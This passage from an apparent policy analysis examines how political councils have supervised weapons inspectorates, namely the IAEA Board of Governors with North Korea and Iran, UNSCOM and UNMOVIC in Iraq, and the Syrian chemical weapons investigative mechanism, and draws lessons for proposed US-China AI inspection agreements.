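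Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that, on the day Baruch spoke, many other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Some later looked for wording that would have the same effect without the word "veto", according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Their doubts were reasonable, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States against its will would have meant a war between great powers, whatever the voting rule. A no-veto clause could at most have made the violation official and freed the other states to respond.

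The evidence suggests that the Baruch Plan failed for deeper reasons than the dispute over the veto. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined" and reports that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. A compromise on the veto would not have changed the fact that one government had to take the larger risk first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while America still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required America to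 destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

### The settlement in the IAEA Statute

Governments signed the IAEA Statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. They gave up on international ownership and disarmament. The Statute's voting rules are close to what Gromyko had described.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Soviet position, 1946–47 | IAEA Statute |
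|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The international authority | States | States and their companies |
| How does the control body decide on inspections? | Without a veto | By majority "in appropriate cases" | By majority of the Board |
| Who punishes a violator? | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | The Security Council, with a veto | The Security Council, with a veto; the Board can cut nuclear assistance |
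| What happens to existing bombs? | Their owners dispose of them once controls work | Their owners destroy them first | The Statute does not cover them |

The Agency's political council is the Board of Governors. The Director General is "subject to the control of the Board of Governors" and works under regulations that the Board adopts. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, in which every member state has one vote. The Statute has no procedure for dismissing the Director General.

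The staff, including the Director General, may not seek or receive instructions "from any source external to the Agency", and member states promise not to try to influence them. A single government therefore may not instruct an inspector. But the Board is part of the Agency, so the governments on it may instruct the staff by a vote.

The Board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. It also designates the most advanced state in any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover. In practice this produces 13 designated members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with regional quotas. An elected member cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. A designated member can return every year, so the leading nuclear powers, including all five permanent members of the Security Council,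 can stay on the Board indefinitely.

No member of the Board has a veto. Most decisions need a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24. If all 35 members voted yes or no, a resolution would need 18 votes to pass, but if eight abstained it would need only 14. A government that dislikes a resolution but abstains to avoid being seen opposing it therefore makes the resolution easier to pass than if it had voted no.

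The IAEA budget needs a two-thirds majority in the Board and another in the General Conference. If every Board member votes, twelve can block it. If the Conference rejects the estimates, it returns them to the Board, and the 1956 Statute has no rule that keeps the old budget in force in the meantime. MIRI's proposal has the same gap, though IAEA members usually settle the budget by consensus.

The rules on violations are stricter. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If so, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to all Agency members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board may also stop nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership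 rights. These penalties hurt a state that depends on the Agency for help but matter little to one that has decided to build a bomb.

So the Board can override its inspectors' conclusion by declining to find a violation, but it cannot lawfully keep the evidence from its 35 member governments. It also cannot close the Agency, which has no expiry date. Amending the Statute requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, then ratification by two-thirds of all member states. Even harmless amendments can stall under this process. One that the Conference approved in 1999 to enlarge the Board still lacked enough ratifications 25 years later.

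### Inspection rights come from agreements with each state

Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to admit its inspectors. Under its Statute, the Agency applies safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, when one or more states request them or accept them along with nuclear assistance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made safeguards compulsory for most countries. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that lasts as long as the state remains in the treaty.

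These agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s. Besides routine visits, the model allows a special inspection if the Agency considers the state's information and the routine visits insufficient. Inspectors need the state's agreement to visit a site outside the usual list. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay, even while a dispute continues. The Board's vote places a clear legal duty on the state, but inspectors still cannot enter unless the state lets them in.

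A state may also object to individual inspectors. The Agency must then propose others, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Neither MIRI draft has such a rule. The rule is only a partial remedy, as Iran showed in September 2023 when it withdrew its approval of several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. Director General Rafael Grossi protested that this seriously harmed the Agency's work, but he acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

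The agreements also protect the inspectorate from the Board. Under the model text, the Agency has a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. If a majority of the Board ordered the Director General to stop inspecting one country, the Agency would be breaking its agreement with that country. The Board has wide control over the staff, but it has no express power to suspend inspections, and reading one into its general powers would conflict with this obligation.

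The NPT does not require inspections in the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They accept inspections voluntarily and can keep facilities out of them. This exemption let the IAEA avoid the deadlock of 1946. The great powers supervise the inspectors but are not seriously inspected themselves, so they do not need a veto to protect their own sites.

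### North Korea refuses a special inspection, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this. Plutonium decays at known rates, so a laboratory can estimate when it was separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it might have had much more than it had declared.

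American satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. North Korea had not declared either as a waste store. Samples of the waste could have helped settle how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also objected to the Agency's use of intelligence from the United States, with which it was still formally at war.

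This was a fair test of a political council, because the inspectors were asking governments to back them on evidence that came partly from one member's intelligence. The Board viewed the photographs in a closed session and backed the inspectors, calling on North Korea on 25 February to admit them within a month. Fifteen days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which would also have ended its safeguards agreement.

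On 1 April the Board voted 28 to two, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China voted against, but it had a veto only in the Security Council. The Council's resolution of 11 May, on which China abstained, called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT and comply, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but still did not open the two sites.

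In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA Board of Governors cut off most technical assistance to the country on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

In October 1994 a deal made outside the Board postponed the special inspection. The United States agreed to arrange for two new power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not have to resolve the questions about its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The United States, whose photographs had prompted the special inspection, had therefore agreed to wait years for it. It had a good reason, since the freeze stopped North Korea from making more plutonium at Yongbyon,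 while inspecting the waste sites could only reveal what it had already made. The reactors were never finished. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Agency never carried out the special inspection.

### The Board closes an inquiry on Iran, 2015

The clearest candidate for an override by the Board itself came 22 years after the North Korean dispute. The IAEA had spent years investigating whether Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for finishing the investigation by the end of the year.

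The Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board his final assessment on 2 December. He concluded that Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some had continued afterwards. The activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and he had no credible indications that any took place after 2009. Some issues remained unresolved, notably a building at the Parchin military site, where the evidence did not support Iran's explanation. On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the subject by consensus.

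Critics could fairly object that the diplomats had set the end date before the inspectors knew the answers. Iran also had less reason to explain itself once it knew the file would close. But the Board did not alter Amano's findings or tell him what to conclude, and it left the Agency's rights under the safeguards agreement unchanged. It decided to stop asking about the past so that a deal with stronger inspections could begin. That decision is open to doubt, but a political council exists to make decisions of this kind.

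The closure also ended only one line of questioning and left the Agency able to investigate further. After Israel obtained an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, inspectors visited places that Iran had never declared and found traces of uranium. The Agency opened a new inquiry under its ordinary safeguards powers, without asking the Board to reopen the old one.

### Iran shuts out the inspectors, 2025–26

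The new inquiry led to a second confrontation on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained the uranium traces (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. They never went because Israel began bombing that day (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). The United States soon joined in.

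Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A law that took effect in early July required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. Iran had in effect given itself an override power that its safeguards agreement does not provide for. Unlike a Chinese veto under MIRI's November draft, Iran's refusal was a breach, and the Board could treat it as one.

Inspectors regained only partial access. Iran and the Agency agreed on practical arrangements in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to several facilities unaffected by the bombing, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. They did not get into the bombed sites, including the three main enrichment plants. By then UN sanctions on Iran had also returned. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

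The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, who said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the damaged facilities "materially impossible." Iran also complained that the United States had bombed its nuclear sites and then sponsored resolutions demanding that Iran open them. Unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels may well keep inspectors out of some buildings, but they do not explain why Iran would not provide updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without admitting inspectors.

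The Board was slow to report Iran. The Statute provides that it "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. An opinion article, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), counts three occasions on which the Board put off the report, in September and November 2025 and March 2026. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

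With 26 votes counted, 14 would have been enough to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China could not block the referral at the Board, but each could veto any action in the Security Council. In a joint statement with Iran, they argued that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The second argument misdescribes the Statute, which leaves the finding of non-compliance to the Board, a body of governments. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

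The same procedure had a different result twenty years earlier, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Board's powers were the same in both years, but the permanent members' willingness to act on its report was different.

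By mid-November 2026 the inspectors had little left to report on. They had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility since, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and the Agency could not conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. Before the attacks in June 2025, it had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan facility was, but none of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

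Grossi proposed gradual technical steps towards a return. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. A few days later, Grossi told the Board that the Agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months.

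### Has the Board or the inspected state been the greater threat?

In these disputes, the inspected states did far more damage to inspections than the Board did. North Korea and Iran kept inspectors away from the places that mattered. At worst, the Board closed a historical inquiry to fit a diplomatic timetable and delayed a report that the Security Council was unlikely to act on.

Some of the Board's caution is better understood as a result of the inspected state's power than as a separate threat. North Korea gave notice to leave the NPT within weeks of the Board's demand for access. Iran responded to the 2006 referral by ending its voluntary application of a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. A Board member who wants inspections to continue therefore has a reason to vote for delay, and a government that controls inspectors' access can influence the Board without having a seat on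 it.

The Director General may become cautious too. In the three decades after 1993, the Agency did not demand another special inspection against a state's wishes. It may have found easier ways to gain access, since the protocol that Iran stopped applying was designed partly to let inspectors into undeclared sites without a confrontation. Successive Directors General may also have chosen not to ask because they expected a refusal or a divided Board. Voting records cannot show which explanation is right, because there is no vote on an inspection that nobody requests.

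A larger reason for caution about the Board's record is that its most powerful members have seldom had to vote on inspectors who threatened their own secrets. An AI agreement between the United States and China would put both under inspection from the first day, as the Baruch Plan would have done with the United States and the Soviet Union. The IAEA's experience is good evidence that a council can supervise inspectors by majority vote without making them ineffective when the suspect is a weaker state, but it is poor evidence of how the United States or China would vote if its own data centres were under suspicion.

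Governments other than the council's members and the inspected state can also stop an inspection. Inspectors were due to visit Isfahan on 13 June 2025, and Iran was cooperating, at least on paper, but Israel's attack prevented the visit. Both MIRI drafts allow governments to attack AI hardware as a last resort. Such an attack might destroy much of its target and still, as in Iran, leave inspectors unable to find out what had survived.

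## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2007

Unlike the IAEA's Board of Governors, the UN Security Council could close the inspectorate it supervised in Iraq. The Council created the inspectorate by its own decision in 1991, replaced it in 1999 and closed the replacement in 2007. Such decisions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, and an abstention does not count as a veto.

### A commission with no end date

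Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Twelve members voted for it on 3 April, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA would handle Iraq's nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would handle the rest.

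In the resolution, the Security Council asked the Secretary-General to plan UNSCOM and submit the plan for its approval, but set no rule on who should head the commission. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar then appointed 21 members and chose Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, as Executive Chairman. Ekéus reported to the Council. In Resolution 715, adopted that October, the Council described UNSCOM as a "subsidiary organ of the Security Council", so the inspectors answered to the Council even though the Secretary-General had picked their chairman.

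Resolution 687 sets no end date for UNSCOM, probably because the Council defined the work by its intended result. The Secretary-General had 45 days to write a plan, and Iraq then had another 45 to hand over its weapons. Iraq also had to promise never to rebuild them, and the Council wanted monitoring to continue for as long as it thought necessary. One speaker in the October debate attacked the monitoring plan as "a new type of occupation", according to the UN Security Council record.

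The ban on buying Iraqi oil had no end date either. It would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place with a veto. This gave Iraq a strong reason to admit inspectors but a weaker reason to satisfy them, because even full disarmament might not end the sanctions.

### The breakdown of 1998

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons and equipment. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had concealed until 1995. After that, the inspectors had little reason to believe Iraqi denials, and they began investigating the security services they suspected of hiding evidence. Some of these services also protected President Saddam Hussein, so investigating them could reveal how he was guarded.

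In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites. The Council endorsed them in Resolution 1154 and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it violated its duty to give access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* summarises. Iraq nevertheless suspended cooperation with inspections in August and ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October. The Council unanimously condemned this five days later, and Iraq backed down in mid-November under threat of bombing.

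On 15 December Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus the year before, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff overnight on American advice, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December, while the Council was still discussing his report.

Council members were still arguing about this a year later (UN, 1999). Malaysia's ambassador said that Butler's report had triggered the bombing and that UNSCOM would otherwise still have been working in Iraq. China's ambassador accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council and of withdrawing without consulting it. He said that hundreds of inspections had gone well and only a few had caused minor problems. The American ambassador blamed Iraq for its history of "cheat and retreat". Butler maintained that his report was accurate and that he had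 a duty to protect his staff.

China's complaint about the withdrawal is weak, because an inspectorate cannot wait for a Council vote when bombs may fall within hours. Its complaint about the report is harder to dismiss. Two permanent members had made clear that they would attack if Iraq failed to cooperate, so Butler's judgement of what counted as full cooperation helped set off a bombing campaign that the Council never voted on.

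### Intelligence gathering under UN cover

For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers, relying largely on unnamed US officials, reported that the accusation was partly true.

From 1996, UNSCOM listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved hidden documents and equipment. It depended on governments, including the United States, Britain and Israel, for equipment and analysis. Scott Ritter, an American inspector closely involved in the work, later wrote that the United States took over the listening in 1998 and shared little of what it heard.

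The newspapers also reported a more serious abuse, in which American technicians allegedly hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. For about three years, the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly did not know about it.

Butler replied that he had accepted help from governments only for disarmament. American officials acknowledged that they had helped UNSCOM get past Iraq's concealment but denied working with it to undermine the Iraqi government. Annan's office said that it had no evidence of spying but warned that spying would damage the UN's disarmament work. In 2002, after he had left the job, Ekéus said that the United States had tried to steer inspections towards its own interests and that some governments had wanted information on Saddam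 Hussein's movements.

The evidence is incomplete, and the US government seems never to have published its own account. But Ritter and Ekéus had both worked at UNSCOM and spent years trying to make the inspections succeed. The United States probably used UNSCOM's access to Iraq for its own purposes. It is much less clear that UNSCOM's leaders agreed to anything beyond the effort to find hidden weapons.

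This is probably the strongest case for making inspectors politically accountable. A government admits foreign experts on the understanding that they will look only for what the agreement bans. If another government uses their access to collect military secrets and then bombs the country, the host has a legitimate complaint, even if it has lied to the inspectors, as Iraq did. Someone outside the inspectorate has to be able to investigate and order a halt.

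The Security Council was badly placed to do this because the United States, the government accused of misusing UNSCOM, could veto any attempt by Iraq's supporters to suspend or close it. The hypothetical council of five faces the same obstacle with the leak to state A. Closer supervision by the Council might also not have exposed the hidden equipment if UNSCOM's managers did not know about it. Rules on who employs the inspectors and who installs their equipment would have dealt with the problem more directly.

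### What Resolution 1284 changed

The Council took a year to agree on a successor. On 17 December 1999 it adopted Resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over UNSCOM's mandate, archives and right of immediate access to any site in Iraq. The main changes concerned who controlled the inspectors, as the text in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* shows.

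| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of head | Secretary-General | Secretary-General, with the Council's approval |
| Staff | Many on loan from governments | UN employees |
| Outside advice | No duty in Resolution 687 to consult the commissioners on reports | College of Commissioners advises on major policy and written reports |
| Reporting line | To the Council | To the Council through the Secretary-General, every three months |
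| Work programme | Inspectors set tasks under plans that the Council had approved | Council approves the list of remaining tasks |
| End date | None | None |

The staffing rule was the most direct answer to the spying reports. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees from taking instructions from any government. An inspector on loan from a government also depends on it for pay and the next posting, and a UN contract reduces that dependence. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first chairman, added his own rule that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in return.

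MIRI's November draft takes the opposite approach by requiring its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. This would be fairer than in Iraq, since both governments would also be inspected, but it would legalize much of the kind of sharing that discredited UNSCOM.

The Council's new power over the appointment mattered almost immediately. Annan first proposed bringing back Ekéus, but Russia, China and France objected. He then chose Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea.

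The College of Commissioners was a panel of outside experts whom the Secretary-General appointed after consulting the Council's members. Under these rules, Butler would have had to consult the College before sending his December 1998 report. It could have advised him to change the report but could not have overruled him. UNSCOM's reports had often reached the Council under a covering letter from the Secretary-General, so the new reporting line was a smaller change than it may appear.

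Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC had to send the Council a programme listing the key remaining disarmament tasks. The resolution required each task to be "clearly defined and precise". These rules would have protected Iraq from inspectors who kept adding demands, but they also let any permanent member veto the programme. The Chinese ambassador openly wanted the Council to have "absolute control" over the new body.

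The resolution did give inspectors more power over sanctions. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days after the new monitoring system became fully operational, the Council intended to suspend most sanctions for 120 days at a time. If the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could veto such a decision, so a report from either head, backed by one permanent member, would have been enough to restore the sanctions. The procedure was never used, because Iraq rejected the resolution and the Council never suspended the sanctions.

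Three permanent members disliked the resolution, but none vetoed it. This may be partly because UNSCOM's mandate had no end date, so a veto would have kept it as the lawful inspectorate and left the sanctions unchanged. China, which called UNSCOM "infamous", had more to gain from a successor that it could help control. The United States also had a reason to accept a replacement, because UNSCOM could no longer get into Iraq.

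### Four years without inspections

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until the autumn of 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion. Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no evidence that Iraq had continued or revived its banned weapons programmes, as its acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, recalled at the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007).

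UNMOVIC presented its list of remaining tasks on 19 March, two days after the UN withdrew the inspectors. The invasion began within hours. As in 1998, governments preparing an attack ended the inspections without a Council vote.

UNMOVIC still had its mandate. In May 2003 the Council said it intended to "revisit" the mandate but set no date. The occupying governments searched for weapons with their own 1,400-member team, the Iraq Survey Group, and UNMOVIC did not return to Iraq. From New York, it analysed satellite images, sent the Council quarterly reports and trained a reserve of 380 experts. It could read the Survey Group's published findings but not the supporting documents, interviews or details of site visits.

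The United States and Britain began pressing to close UNMOVIC shortly after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*. Russia and some other Council members resisted because they wanted the inspectors to help establish what had happened to Iraq's weapons. Since Russia could block the closure and the United States could block the inspectors' return to Iraq, UNMOVIC kept its full legal powers but carried out no inspections.

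A fixed term would have given the advantage to any permanent member that wanted to end UNMOVIC. If Resolution 1284 had set a one-year mandate, the United States or Britain could have ended UNMOVIC alone in December 2003 by vetoing the renewal. Russia later used its veto this way to end an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria.

No government could cut off UNMOVIC's funding either. The commission had received 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food, as UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency* explains. That programme ended in late 2003, but UNMOVIC's account still held about $345.9 million at the end of 2004 (UN, 2005).

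This protection worked against Iraq's new leaders, who asked the Council to close UNMOVIC in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007, while Iraqi oil money paid for its work. An inspected state should not normally be able to dismiss its inspectors by asking, but Iraq had a good argument. The government that had built the weapons was gone, and nobody had found evidence of a revived programme.

### The vote to close UNMOVIC

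On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which immediately ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq office. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Russia, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the issue was very old and the sponsors had met some of Russia's requirements, which "did allow us not to block this resolution", as Heinlein reported for VOA.

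Russia had wanted UNMOVIC to certify that Iraq was free of banned weapons. It had also asked the United States and Britain to give the Council more of the Survey Group's report, but they declined. Russia did obtain closing statements from UNMOVIC and the IAEA, which took the place of a written final report, according to a leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN, *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic* (2007).

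The American and British foreign ministers gave the formal assurance that Iraq had disarmed. In a letter that the UN (2007) reproduces with the resolution, they told the Council that they had taken all appropriate steps to secure or eliminate Iraq's known weapons. Their governments had invaded Iraq partly on the grounds that it had such weapons. South Africa voted to close the inspection body but would have preferred to base the decision on a UN report, and Indonesia had wanted a technical assessment first.

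The assurance was probably right on the main point. The Survey Group found no stockpiles, which embarrassed the governments that had sent it, and UNMOVIC had reached a similar conclusion. But the Council relied on the word of interested governments, which an inspectorate is meant to spare other states from doing.

Perricos told the Council that some questions remained open. UNMOVIC did not know the whereabouts of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Someone had broken into sealed bunkers at Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. Samples, interviews and the Survey Group's records could have settled some of these questions, he said, but others would have remained open regardless. He left the Council to decide whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty".

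The American diplomats were less respectful of Perricos in private. They claimed in their cable that Council members had agreed for at least two years that UNMOVIC had no role in Iraq, but that he had lobbied to keep it running and find future work for its staff. Perricos told the Council that he had repeatedly asked its members to revisit the mandate and agree on how to close the file. Both accounts may be true, because an orderly technical conclusion would also have kept his staff employed for longer. The mandate had no review date, so the Council could put off answering him for years.

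### The archives, money and staff

UNMOVIC's files contained information that could help someone build weapons and information that governments had shared in confidence. Its property included missile engines, artillery shells and bombs. Resolution 1762 asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive information under strict control. Council members later suggested restricting access to "confidential" papers for 30 years, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council*. Two days before the vote to close it, UNMOVIC published an edited history of more than 1,000 pages covering Iraq's weapons programmes and the lessons of the inspections.

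In August 2007, during the clear-out, UNMOVIC material on UN premises raised fears of a chemical hazard, apparently a false alarm, according to the *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

Most of the remaining money went back to Iraq. In 2005 the Secretary-General proposed moving about $220 million out of UNMOVIC's account, including about $200 million for a development fund for Iraq. According to a letter from the UN Security Council, by November 2007 the UN had transferred another $25.1 million to the fund and set aside $12 million for unpaid bills, archiving and the disposal of property.

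Fourteen employees stayed on contracts until 10 October to organise the archives. The 380 trained experts on the roster no longer had an organisation to call them up. The resolution encouraged governments to maintain similar expertise but did not assign the roster to another UN body, an omission South Africa had criticised before the vote.

The Council left Iraq's disarmament obligations in force. A British official told the Arms Control Association that the old restrictions, including the 150 km limit on missile range, still applied. But no international inspection body was now responsible for checking Iraq's missiles or biological laboratories. Routine international inspection of its chemical sites became possible only in 2009, when Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

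## Mandates that expire unless the council renews them: Syria and North Korea

Unlike UNMOVIC, two later Security Council bodies had fixed-term mandates, and Russia alone ended both by vetoing their renewal. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria, ended in November 2017. The Panel of Experts on North Korea, which tracked breaches of UN sanctions, ended in April 2024. At least eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew each mandate.

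### One year to identify the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and gave up its declared stockpile. Reports of gas attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, sent a Fact-Finding Mission that could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but had no mandate to identify the attacker.

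To fill this gap, the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, in August 2015. The Council's *Resolution 2235* (2015) required Syria to give the investigators access to any place, person or material they had reasonable grounds to think relevant. It gave the mechanism a one-year mandate, which the Council could extend "if it deems it necessary".

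By the time the mandate came up for renewal in autumn 2016, the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group (ISIL) for one sulphur mustard attack. On 31 October the Council extended the mandate by just under three weeks to allow more time to reach agreement, according to UN News' *Security Council extends mandate of UN-OPCW body on chemical weapons use* (2016). On 17 November it unanimously renewed the mandate for another year. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for the renewal despite the three findings against the Syrian government. It had negotiated the text with the United States and obtained wording that encouraged more attention to ISIL and other armed groups, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2319* (2016).

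The late renewal still did damage. Experienced staff had left while their jobs were in doubt, and Uruguay's ambassador later recalled that the mechanism could not operate for six months. The Secretary-General did not appoint a new three-member leadership until 27 April 2017, more than five months into the twelve-month term and after the worst attack the mechanism would investigate.

### The evidence from Khan Shaykhun

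On 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed around 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. The United States blamed the Syrian government and three days later fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase, from which it believed the attack had come.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes how investigators narrowed eight possible explanations down to an aerial bomb or a device set off on the ground. They used videos and satellite images to trace the sarin to a crater that appeared that morning. Outside experts judged that a heavy object travelling at high speed had most likely made the crater, because a device on the ground would have done more damage around it. They could not completely rule out such a device. Syrian aircraft were close to the town at the time, although the investigators could not identify their type or prove that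 they had taken off from Shayrat. A laboratory study found that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from Syria's original stockpile.

On this evidence, the mechanism's leaders were "confident" that Syria was responsible. The same report blamed ISIL for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. In *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, Hart counts six attributions over the mechanism's life, four to the Syrian government and two to non-state groups.

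Russia attacked the report in writing and in the Council. The table lists Russia's main criticisms, from a letter by the Russian Federation (2017), alongside the investigators' answers.

| Russia's criticism | The investigators' answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody inspected Khan Shaykhun | A listed terrorist group held the town, and somebody had filled the crater with concrete, so the risk outweighed what a visit could add |
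| Unidentified people collected samples and bomb fragments, with no secure record of who had handled them | They relied only on information that independent sources corroborated |
| A team went to Shayrat in October but took no samples | The base covers about 10 km², and they had little chance of finding traces of one bomb without knowing where to look |
| Syria's 2013 declaration described its sarin recipe, so others could have copied it | The laboratory finding concerns where the chemical came from, not who released the sarin |
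| Hospitals recorded 57 of 247 patients as arriving before the attack | Irregularities of this kind did not call the findings into question |

Some of these answers are better than others. The OPCW had partly made up for the missing custody records by using DNA to link samples from the town to victims its own staff had interviewed, and samples that the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin. But the investigators never explained the hospital times, and their reason for taking no samples at Shayrat is weak. Russia pointed out that Syria had declared where on the base it had once stored chemical weapons, which would have given them a place to start sampling. A negative result would have proved little, but collecting the samples would have removed a complaint that Russia later used.

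Even so, the investigators' conclusion is much more likely than Russia's conclusion that somebody staged the attack. Staging it would have required a large amount of sarin that chemists would mistake for Syria's, and a crater that experts would mistake for a bomb crater. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan also doubted parts of the report but still wanted the mechanism to continue, which shows that governments can dispute a report without abolishing the body that wrote it.

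### The vetoes of October and November 2017

The United States proposed a one-year renewal on 24 October, two days before the report was due. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked the Council to wait until 7 November so that it could read the report first. The Council refused by eight votes to four, with three abstentions. Russia then vetoed the renewal, and three more attempts to renew the mandate followed.

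| Date in 2017 | Draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
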